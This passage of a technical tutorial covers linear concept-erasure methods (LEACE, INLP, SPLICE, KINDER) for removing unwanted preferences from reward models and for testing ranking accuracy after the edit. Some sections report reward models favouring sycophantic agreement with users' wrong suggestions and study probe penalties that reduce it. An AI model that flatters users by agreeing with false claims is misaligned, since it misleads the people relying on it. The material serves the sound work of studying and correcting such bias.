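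Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Since $p$ has length one, the average squared change in the hidden state is $u^\top \Sigma u$. To minimise it subject to $u \cdot p = 1$, introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative of $u^\top \Sigma u - \lambda(u \cdot p - 1)$ to zero. This gives $2\Sigma u = \lambda p$, so $u$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}p$, and the constraint fixes the multiple:

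$$u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}p}{p^\top \Sigma^{-1} p}.$$

The edit changes an answer's score by $-(w \cdot p)\,u \cdot (h - \bar h)$, which has mean square $(w \cdot p)^2\, u^\top \Sigma u$. The same $u$ therefore also minimises the change in scores. Belrose and colleagues prove more generally that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that makes the averages equal produces a smaller change, under any measure of size that comes from an inner product.

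The vector $\Sigma^{-1}p$, which appeared earlier as the weights of the best classifier for normally distributed groups, is a poor direction to subtract but a good measure of how much of the feature a hidden state contains. LEACE uses these weights to decide how much to subtract along the difference of means. In the two-entry example, $u = (1, -1)$ measures $z$ exactly, and subtracting $z$ times $(1, 0)$ leaves $(q, q)$. Plain nulling leaves $(0, q)$ because it deletes the quality in the first entry along with the tone. If $q$ has variance 1, the average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for plain nulling. Belrose and colleagues use the same example with the entries swapped.

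They write the formula in a form that also covers features with more than two values:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \bar h).$$

The whitening transformation $W$ rescales the hidden states so that their entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the whitened states covary with the feature, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that for a two-valued feature, LEACE removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates.

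Whitening keeps the edit small. If the edit relied on a component that varies widely across answers to measure the feature, it would move many answers a long way. Whitening gives such a component less weight.

### LEACE in the three-entry example

The previous section's example had entries for correctness, confident wording and completeness, a reward head of $(2, 1, 1)$ and a contaminated direction $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Suppose the entries are uncorrelated across the answers the model scores, with variances 4, 1 and 1. Then

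$$\Sigma^{-1}p = (0.15,\; 0.8,\; 0), \qquad p^\top \Sigma^{-1} p = 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73,$$

and since $w \cdot p = 2$, the edited head is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot p)\,u = (2, 1, 1) - \frac{2}{0.73}\,(0.15,\; 0.8,\; 0) \approx (1.59,\; -1.19,\; 1).$$

The next table compares this with the original head and with plain nulling at full strength. The mean squared change excludes any constant shift common to all the scores.

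| Edit | Reward head | Correct, hedged | Wrong, confident | Correct, brief | Doubtful, thorough | Mean squared change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Plain nulling | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 1.0 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 8.32 |
| LEACE | (1.59, −1.19, 1) | 1.99 | −2.58 | 1.59 | 1.5 | 5.48 |

Both edits correct the first ranking, but only LEACE also keeps the correct, brief answer ahead of the doubtful, thorough one, by just 0.09 points. LEACE reduces the weight on correctness less than the other edit does because correctness varies most across answers, so changing its weight would change the scores most.

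LEACE limits the damage from a contaminated direction but does not remove the contamination, and it penalises confident wording more than plain nulling does. A shift along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ must leave the score of either edited head unchanged, so a head that keeps more weight on correctness must also penalise confidence more. Between two equally correct answers, one extra unit of confident wording now lowers the score by 1.19 points, compared with 0.6 after plain nulling.

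The outcome also depends on the variances. If wording had variance 4 and correctness had variance 1, the same formula would give the head $(-0.31,\; 0.23,\; 1)$, which scores wrong answers above right ones and still rewards confidence. LEACE protects what varies most, whether or not it is task signal. The next section covers some newer methods that explicitly protect a named task.

Estimating $\Sigma$ takes more data than estimating $p$. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct values, so a few hundred contrast pairs are far too few. The erasure still works with a rough estimate, because dividing by $p^\top \Sigma^{-1} p$ guarantees $u \cdot p = 1$ for any invertible covariance matrix, but the change to the hidden state may be larger than necessary. The developer can therefore compute $p$ from contrast pairs and $\Sigma$ from a large number of ordinary,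 unlabelled answers, preferably ones like those the model will score.

### Evidence that smaller edits do less damage

Belrose and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with LEACE. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. LEACE lost 2.0 points of accuracy by removing one direction, while INLP lost 5.7 points by removing 300, though the two experiments had slightly different starting points. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE, which performed almost as well.

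The contrast was sharper for part of speech, a feature with 18 values. In BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two edits also suggested different layers where BERT uses this information, since INLP had its largest effect on the model's predictions at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Because INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions, its effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

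The best evidence for whitening comes from a comparison with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the same covariance directions by plain orthogonal projection. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models and measured their text-prediction loss in bits per byte. LLaMA-7B's loss was 0.69 before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE raised the loss less than SAL did in all seven models. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so whitening may not account for the whole difference.

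None of these experiments used a reward model. Nobody has published a direct comparison of LEACE and plain nulling for hedging, so the expected advantage rests on the theory and on these results from other models.

### INLP on reward models

Fein and colleagues used the logistic classifiers from their separate check as the first round of an INLP test. They then removed each classifier's direction and trained a second classifier on what remained. The table gives the AUC of both classifiers, where 0.5 is chance. For answer position, they report the AUC for the position that was easiest to tell from the other three.

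| Reward model | Length | Position | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.812 → 0.525 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 1.000 → 0.516 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.931 → 0.561 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 1.000 → 0.546 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.869 → 0.524 |

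For hedging, removing one direction brought every model close to chance. This is encouraging for the running case, but all the hedged texts used the same phrase, which makes a single direction more likely to suffice. More information about length remained, especially in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Fein and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents length along several directions.

That may be right, but an AUC of 0.770 after one round doesn't establish it. In the two-entry example, confidence shifts the hidden state along only one direction, yet the first round of INLP lowers the AUC only from 1.00 to 0.76. Some signal remains because INLP removed the direction of the classifier's weights instead of the difference of means. By the theorem, removing the difference of means at full strength would have left no useful linear predictor of length on the texts used to compute it. Repeating the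 test on held-out texts with the difference of means removed would be more informative.

The AUC also poorly predicts how well the edit repairs the scores. Nulling the length direction made length much harder to detect in Skywork-Llama-8B than in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, but it closed only about a quarter of the accuracy gap between concise and verbose answers in the Llama model, compared with about three quarters in the Qwen model.

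### When a fixed linear head needs less than this

A fixed linear head gives hedged and direct answers the same average score if $w' \cdot p = 0$. Erasure makes the average scores equal for every possible linear head, including those the developer will never use.

For a two-valued feature, this extra protection has no downside if the developer uses LEACE, because editing the hidden states produces the same ranking as editing the head with $w' = w - (w \cdot p)\,u$. INLP, however, can damage the task signal. Once the head has no component along $p$, further rounds do not improve the average scores on the texts used to compute $p$, and they change the head's output only by removing directions it uses. A developer who intends to keep the model's linear head therefore has little reason to run INLP as an edit.

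Liu and colleagues cite LEACE as a motivation for BiasReducer's edit to the reward head, but they subtract a multiple of the covariance direction $C$. To remove the head's component along $C$ with the smallest change in scores, the LEACE version would instead subtract a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}C$. They don't report trying this.

Full erasure becomes worthwhile when the reward head may later be replaced. If a developer edits only the head, a new one trained on the same preference data can relearn the old preference, because the hidden states still contain the feature. Erasing the feature first makes this harder but does not rule it out. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, and the gap between men and women rose from 0.084 to 0.158. LEACE had made the average vectors for men and women equal over the whole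 dataset, but they could still differ within a profession. Similarly, a refitted reward head could learn to penalise hedging among correct answers and favour it among incorrect ones, or the reverse, while the overall averages stayed equal.

A single condition on the head is also not enough for edits at an earlier layer, because later layers transform the hidden state before it reaches the head. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited states to the second layer, and repeats the process through the last layer. Fitting every layer on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

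### Nonlinear readers

A head with even one hidden layer can use information that linear erasure leaves behind. Suppose the component along some direction is 1 for half of the hedged answers, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all direct answers. Both groups average 0, but squaring the component separates them perfectly. The neural network that recovered gender from the edited GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy must have used some nonlinear pattern.

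Quadratic methods address the simplest such patterns. According to a comparison by Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, QLEACE, a quadratic version of LEACE, has a closed form and protects against every quadratic predictor. Kernel methods go further by applying a linear method to a long list of nonlinear features of the hidden state. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), for example, extends the game between a projection and a classifier to this setting.

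An edit that protects against one kind of nonlinear classifier often fails against another. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel did no better than chance on the same edited GloVe vectors from which the neural network could recover the erased information. Belrose and colleagues report that erasure fitted with one kernel generalises poorly to others. They conjecture that no tractable edit can defeat every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the data-generating process is known in detail.

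Two recent methods match more than the averages of the groups' distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' distributions similar. The number of dimensions it keeps controls the trade-off between erasing the feature and preserving everything else. Because this matching does not guarantee equal averages, the method applies an orthogonal version of LEACE first.

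KINDER converts each hidden state into random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of its entries. It averages these features within each group and projects out the directions in which the group averages differ. This removes nonlinear differences with linear algebra, but the output is no longer in the original reward head's input space, so the developer has to train a new head. The guarantee of independence holds only to the extent that the features capture the difference between the groups, and it assumes a particular model of that difference.

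For a reward model that keeps its linear head, these methods require extra work and create a new risk to the task signal, only to guard against classifiers the model doesn't use. They make more sense for a model with a nonlinear head, or for hidden states that other people will use in ways the developer can't foresee.

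## Keeping the task signal where it overlaps with the unwanted preference

In the three-entry example, LEACE cut the weight on correctness from 2 to 1.59, although the developer wanted to keep it. A head $(a, b, c)$ that is unaffected by shifts along $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ must have $b = -0.75a$, so each point of weight it keeps on correctness brings a penalty of 0.75 on confident wording. The developer can choose how much weight to keep on correctness, but can't avoid this tradeoff while using this direction.

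### Erasure with a second condition

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extend LEACE so that the developer can name the information to protect. Their method, SPLICE, needs two labels for each text: the feature $z$ to remove and a task label $y$ to keep, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It looks for a matrix $P$ that satisfies

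$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, y).$$

The first condition, which LEACE also imposes, prevents any linear predictor from recovering the feature. The second leaves the covariance between the hidden state and the task label unchanged, so if the reward head stays the same, the score's covariance with correctness does too. Of the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the hidden states least.

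For a two-valued feature and a single task label, the edit has the same form as LEACE, $h' = h - (u \cdot (h - \bar h))\,p$ with $u \cdot p = 1$. Writing $t$ for $\mathrm{Cov}(h, y)$, the new condition is $u \cdot t = 0$, so moving a hidden state along $t$ doesn't change how much the edit subtracts. Solving with two Lagrange multipliers instead of one shows that the mean squared change is the LEACE value multiplied by

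$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{p^\top \Sigma^{-1} t}{\sqrt{(p^\top \Sigma^{-1} p)\,(t^\top \Sigma^{-1} t)}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions after whitening. If they are at right angles, SPLICE gives the same edit as LEACE, so protecting the task signal requires no extra change.

In the example, let the task label be the correctness entry, so $t$ points along $(1, 0, 0)$. The conditions give $u = (0, 1.25, 0)$, and the edited head is $(2, 1, 1) - 2u = (2, -1.5, 1)$. Since $\rho^2 \approx 0.12$, the mean squared change in score rises by 14%, from 5.48 to 6.25. The table compares the edits on the same four answers as before.

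| Edit | Reward head | Lead of correct, hedged over wrong, confident | Lead of correct, brief over doubtful, thorough | Mean squared change in score | Correlation of score with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Plain nulling | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 2.3 | −0.7 | 8.32 | 0.81 |
| LEACE | (1.59, −1.19, 1) | 4.57 | 0.09 | 5.48 | 0.90 |
| SPLICE | (2, −1.5, 1) | 5.75 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.91 |
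| Nulling the clean direction (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 |

SPLICE restores the correct, brief answer's original lead, but that lead of 5.75 comes largely from penalising confidence more heavily than the other edits do. The clean direction does better on every measure except the size of the first lead, which doesn't need to be large. So a constraint is a fallback for when the developer can't write better contrast pairs.

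A developer who trusts $t$ can instead clean the direction before using it. Subtracting from $p$ its component along correctness and rescaling gives $(0, 1, 0)$, and nulling that direction gives the head in the last row. A linear predictor can then still tell confident texts from hedged ones. Holstege and colleagues note that several earlier methods also protected the task by removing a different subspace and gave up the guarantee. This is often a good tradeoff for repairing a score, because the remaining gap between the two groups' average scores reflects how much more often the confident texts were correct.

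Both approaches depend on a good task direction. If the correct answers used to estimate $t$ also tended to sound confident, $t$ might come out as $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. SPLICE would then produce the head $(6.29, -4.71, 1)$, with a mean squared change of 106. It is safer to compute $t$ from correct and incorrect answers that share the same wording, such as "The answer is …".

### When the two directions coincide

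If $t$ is a multiple of $p$, no solution exists, because the first condition requires $u \cdot p = 1$ and the second requires $u \cdot p = 0$. Holstege and colleagues exclude this case by assuming in their theorem that the two sets of directions share only the zero vector.

Even when a solution exists, it can be useless. Suppose the direction were $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$, which is mostly correctness. Keeping the weight on correctness at 2 would then require a weight of −6.86 on wording, so one unit of confident wording would lower an answer's score by nearly seven points. The mean squared change would be about 62. The developer can compute $1/(1-\rho^2)$ before editing, and a large value is a reason to look for better pairs instead.

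### The constraint matters only if the head stays

Holstege and colleagues prove that the second condition makes no difference if the developer retrains the head afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the example, once an edit has deleted $p$, any linear head on the edited states computes some score $v \cdot h$ with $v \cdot p = 0$. A head can compute every such score after plain nulling, LEACE or SPLICE, so retraining produces the same scores in each case, provided the loss has a single minimum. The amount of linear information lost about the task therefore depends on what the edit deletes, and is the same for all three methods.

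SPLICE and LEACE usually give different scores when the head is fixed or regularised. Holstege and colleagues expect SPLICE to do better in these cases, but they do not prove it and say they lack a theory of when it should beat LEACE. Preserving the covariance with correctness doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the edit can also add variation to the scores. The case for using SPLICE in a reward model with its original head therefore depends on experiments.

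In one experiment on biographies, the task was to tell professors from people in other jobs, and the feature to remove was gender. Holstege and colleagues varied how often gender and profession matched in the training data and tested on data in which they were unrelated. When they matched in 90% of the training biographies, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL, the plain orthogonal projection, kept 0.1%. SPLICE keeps all of it by construction. After a regularised refit, SPLICE was more accurate than both, and its lead grew with the correlation. The lead disappeared when the regularisation was weakened, as the theorem predicts. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where gender and profession overlap less, SPLICE and LEACE both reached 81.1% accuracy with a fixed head.

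Another experiment is closer to the problem of confident wording because it separates legitimate and illegitimate uses of the same signal. Holstege and colleagues gave language models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which was high for plumbers, and a factual score, which was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype score and keep that of the factual score. In all three models, every method reduced the stereotype multiplier from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no influence. The table shows the multiplier for the factual score.

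| Language model | Before | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE retained the most factual influence in every model, but it did not hold that influence constant. It raised the multiplier by more than half in both Llama 2 models and lowered it by about 30% in Llama 3. Applying it to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised the multiplier to 78. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the task covariance over keeping changes small, and that it can distort the hidden states. In a reward model, a fivefold increase in the influence of "correctness" would also increase the influence of everything correlated with the correctness label in the data.

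### What perfect erasure can keep

SPLICE and LEACE guard only against linear predictors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information can survive if no predictor of any kind can recover the feature. They assume that there are finitely many possible hidden states and that none of them occurs both with and without the feature. Let $X$ be the original hidden state, $Z$ the edited one and $A$ the feature. If $Z$ contains no information about $A$, then

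$$I(Z; X) \le H(X \mid A).$$

The left side is the number of bits the edited state retains about the original, and the right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the feature is known. For a feature with two equally common values, the unavoidable loss is one bit, which is tiny for a vector with thousands of entries. An edit that keeps more than the bound must leak at least one bit about the feature for each extra bit kept. Perfect erasure can reach the bound only when the two groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. When the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible but keeps less.

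The bound applies to all information about the hidden state, not only information about correctness. Suppose there are four equally common states: hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and correct, and direct and wrong. One edit merges the two correct states and the two wrong ones. This hides the tone and keeps one bit, which identifies whether the answer is correct. Another edit merges "hedged and correct" with "direct and wrong", and the remaining two states with each other. This also hides the tone and keeps one bit, but that bit gives no information about correctness, because each merged state is correct half the time. Both edits reach the bound, so a method that only maximizes retained information could produce either one.

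When tone and correctness are related, erasing tone completely also removes some of the task signal. Suppose 80% of direct answers and 50% of hedged ones are correct, and the two kinds are equally common. After perfect erasure, any classifier that uses only the edited hidden state must label answers "correct" at the same rate $q$ in both groups. It therefore mislabels at least $|0.8 - q|$ of the direct answers and $|0.5 - q|$ of the hedged ones. These add up to at least 0.3, so the classifier is wrong about at least 15% of all answers, even if the original hidden state identified every correct answer.

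### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tried to repair the preference for agreement by nulling, but failed. They added "I think the answer is …" to each question and checked which answer the reward model ranked first. Agreement is harmful when the suggestion is wrong but helpful when it is right. On questions that the four newer models answered correctly without a suggestion, they ranked a wrong suggestion first in 24% to 58% of cases and a right one first in 84% to nearly 100%. DeBERTa barely distinguished between the two, ranking 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of right ones first.

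The next table shows the effect of nulling the agreement direction on two of the four datasets. It counts harmful agreement on questions the model got right without a suggestion, and helpful agreement on questions it got wrong.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC: harmful | GSM8K-MC: helpful | BigBench: harmful | BigBench: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% → 78.5% | 61.1% → 24.6% | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
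| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% → 22.3% | 35.3% → 26.9% | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% → 46.9% | 50.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Harmful agreement fell by about 6 points and helpful agreement by about 24, averaged over all five models and four datasets. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with signals the reward model needs.

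Part of the loss comes from how the table counts agreement. A reward model that ignored the user would score zero in every column, because it would keep its own right answer when the suggestion was wrong and its own wrong answer when the suggestion was right. When both figures fall, as they did for Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, the edit has done roughly what it was meant to do. A better direction could hardly have spared the helpful agreement, because in both columns the user contradicts the answer the model would have chosen, and only the model's confidence in that answer could separate the two cases. A better measure of damage to the task signal would count both kinds of agreement on questions the model answers correctly without a suggestion. There, a model that ignored the user would agree with 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of right ones.

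This explanation doesn't cover AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC. Shrinking a bonus for agreement should lower both harmful and helpful agreement, but harmful agreement rose by 13 points while helpful agreement fell by 69. After the edit, the model preferred the wrong answer in most cases where the user was right and in most cases where the user was wrong, so nulling probably removed or reversed some of its information about correctness. This is plausible because the direction computed from the contrast pairs can mix agreement with correctness. A constraint on correctness might have prevented this failure, but it couldn't have enabled the model to identify cases where the user knew better.

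### What the classifiers add

Fein and colleagues also ran their two-round INLP test on agreement and on model style, a preference for text that resembles a particular language model's output. The table gives the AUC of the first and second classifiers.

| Reward model | Agreement: harmful or helpful | Model style |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |
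| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |

The classifiers in the agreement column had to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one, so every text in the comparison agrees with the user. If anything, the low values suggest that the two kinds of agreement share a direction, as Fein and colleagues say, not that agreement lacks one. The values do suggest that a single linear classifier can't reliably detect when agreement is justified, which a selective edit would need to do. Even that is uncertain, because one classifier has to work for all questions at once, whereas a reward model only has to compare answers to the same question.

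For model style, the second classifier scores about 0.535, close to chance, in four of the five reward models. It scores about the same for hedging, which Fein and colleagues class as easy to remove. This test therefore gives little reason to treat style as harder to remove than hedging, except in Skywork-Llama-8B.

### A preference for familiar style

Fein and colleagues measured model style by calculating how probable each answer was, per byte of text, under one language model and subtracting the median of the same quantity for nine others. A positive value means the answer is more typical of that model than of the rest. They did this for each of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, then correlated the values with each reward model's scores.

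Most of the correlations were weak, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models favoured that style, with correlations of at least 0.18. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the style of Qwen3-0.6B, the model it was built on, so the reward models did not simply favour their own base models.

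These figures don't control for answer quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign higher probability to good answers than the other models do, in which case some of the correlation is task signal. Contrast pairs would help, such as the same answer rewritten by two language models and checked for equal content. Fein and colleagues argue that no single linear correction can work for style, because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt, but they don't report testing this by trying to null it.

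### Penalising sycophancy instead of removing agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, report a more encouraging result with a different method. They trained a linear classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's hidden states at layer 16, and subtracted its output $S$ from the score:

$$\hat r = r - \lambda S.$$

The hidden state stays the same, and the classifier's weights only measure how sycophantic an answer is. The two methods also differ in how they set the size of the correction. Nulling does nothing if the reward head already ignores the feature, whereas the penalty applies regardless of what the reward model already prefers. Papadatos and Freedman chose $\lambda$ so that, across answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original score.

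Their choice of labels matters more than the formula. They trained on about 400 examples from four sources. The first was opinion questions, where the sycophantic answer was the one that agreed with the user. A classifier trained on these alone learned to penalise all agreement, so they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. These labels target harmful agreement from the start, whereas Fein and colleagues looked for a direction for agreement in general. The other two sources were open-ended questions and requests for comments on poems.

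In the main test, a user asked for feedback on a poem and said they liked it, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive when the user stated an opinion than when they gave none. For the language model Starling-LM, it was more positive for 70% of the poems when the user said they liked them and for 7% when the user said they disliked them. The difference, 63 percentage points, is called the positivity gap. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

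Papadatos and Freedman then used best-of-N with up to 32 answers from OpenChat-3.5 to each of 300 poems. The gap grew as N increased with the original reward model, UltraRM, but shrank when the penalty was added. In a smaller test with another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap shrank even without the penalty, and shrank faster with it.

This is good evidence that a linear signal can reduce one kind of sycophancy, but it doesn't contradict the results on factual questions. A poem has no correct verdict, so the test can't show whether the penalty also reduces helpful agreement, and Papadatos and Freedman did not measure accuracy or the quality of the feedback. In the poem examples used in training, the sycophantic comments were strongly positive or negative and the others were neutral, so the classifier may partly detect strong opinions. Choosing more neutral comments would narrow the gap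 without making the feedback more honest. Running the penalised reward model on Fein and colleagues' questions, with separate counts for right and wrong suggestions, would show whether the more careful labels avoid the losses that nulling caused.

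## Testing ranking accuracy, score scale and calibration

An edit that corrects the scores of the contrast pairs can still damage the reward model on other answers. Ranking accuracy, score scale and calibration need separate tests, because an edited model can keep its rankings while its scores shrink to a quarter of their former size. It can also keep its rankings and score scale but still favour "high confidence" on questions it gets wrong.

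### Ranking before and after the edit

Fein and colleagues tested ranking on RewardBench2. In most of its items, one answer is better than three others, and the reward model must score that answer highest to be right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The items cover areas such as factuality, maths and safety. An edit that damaged the task signal would lower accuracy, either overall or in one of these areas. The table gives each model's accuracy before any edit, and the change in percentage points after nulling each feature's directions separately and after nulling them all together.

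| Reward model | Accuracy before | All combined | Hedging | Stated confidence | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | −0.8 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | −1.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | −1.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

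Fein and colleagues report that mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all the edits combined. The figures for the individual models give a slightly larger mean loss of 1.0 point. With the hedging edit alone, the four newer models' accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, which is encouraging for the running case. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most in the combined edit, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%, and the length edit alone lowered its accuracy by the same amount. DeBERTa's results provide little evidence either way because its accuracy was already close to chance.

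The developer has to score the model with the same code before and after the edit. Skywork, which developed three of the five models, reports RewardBench2 scores for the unedited versions that are 5 to 9 points below the baselines in the table: 84.1% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 78.2% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 61.3% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. This is perhaps because Skywork averaged the benchmark's categories differently. Comparing the 68.1% that Fein and colleagues report for their edited Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with Skywork's figure would suggest that the edit raised accuracy by nearly 7 points, when it actually lowered it by 1.7.

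### How much loss is acceptable

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for showing that an edit did no harm, because it can miss a difference when the test set is small. A developer could therefore make a harmful edit look harmless by using a smaller test set.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the edit. The developer first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The test assumes that the edit costs at least $\delta$, and it passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. If $L$ is the observed loss and $SE$ its standard error, the edit passes at the 5% level in a large sample when

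$$L + 1.645\,SE < \delta.$$

The left side is the upper end of the plausible range for the true loss. Both versions of the model score the same items, so the test can use the difference on each item, and items the edit doesn't affect add no noise.

Every edit in the table passed with the margin set at 5 points. Fein and colleagues chose this margin because it matches the spread among the five best reward models on the RewardBench2 leaderboard. That is a weak justification, since an edit could turn the best model into the fifth best and still come close to passing. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which gets 10.6% of items wrong, a loss of 5 points would increase errors by almost half.

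Whether the combined edit to AllenAI-Llama-8B passes depends on the margin. Its p-value is between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a standard error of about 1.0 to 1.3 points. This puts the upper end of the plausible range for its loss between 3.5 and 4.1 points. The edit passes with a margin of 5 points, but it would fail with a margin of 3 or with the two-point budget that Liu and colleagues used to choose the strength in BiasReducer.

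A tighter margin needs more data. RewardBench 2 has 1,824 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page. Suppose an edit has no effect on average but changes the outcome on 20% of items. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{0.2/1824}$, or 1.0 point, and a developer would need about 3,100 items for an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin. A single category has far fewer items, so a developer who cares about medical or mathematical answers will probably have to collect more items of that kind. A model can pass overall and still get worse in one category. HARVE, for example, raised one model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard while its accuracy on maths fell by 7 points.

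Developers should set the margin according to how the model will be used, before anyone looks at the results. A developer can reasonably accept losing a point or two of accuracy elsewhere to remove a preference that ranks thousands of wrong answers first. Even a clear pass is limited evidence. *RewardBench 2*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that progress in evaluating reward models has not led to matching progress in the tasks they are used for.

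### Removing random directions for comparison

If an edit lowers accuracy by two points, the removed direction may contain task signal, or the model may lose about that much from deleting anything of similar importance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) faced the same ambiguity in *Amnesic Probing*, where they removed linguistic properties from a language model's hidden states to see whether the model used them. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions and compared the damage.

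Removing a random direction is too weak a control for a reward model with a linear head. In a hidden state $h$ with 4,096 entries, a random direction $p$ is almost at right angles to the reward head $w$, and $w \cdot p$ is typically only 1/64 of the length of $w$. The component $p \cdot h$ is small for the same reason. Nulling $p$ changes the score by the product of the two, so it barely changes the score, and removing almost any real direction will look harmful by comparison.

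A fairer control gives the random direction the same influence on the score. Let $\hat w$ be the reward head scaled to length one, let $\cos\theta = \hat w \cdot p$ for the real direction, and let $r$ be a random direction at right angles to $w$. The control direction is

$$p_{\text{control}} = \cos\theta\;\hat w + \sin\theta\; r.$$

Nulling the control direction moves the reward head exactly as far as nulling $p$ does, but in a random direction. The developer repeats this with about a hundred values of $r$ and compares the drops in accuracy. If nulling $p$ reduces accuracy more than nearly all of the controls do, $p$ probably contains task signal, and the developer needs better contrast pairs. If it reduces accuracy less, there is some evidence that $p$ is specific to the feature.

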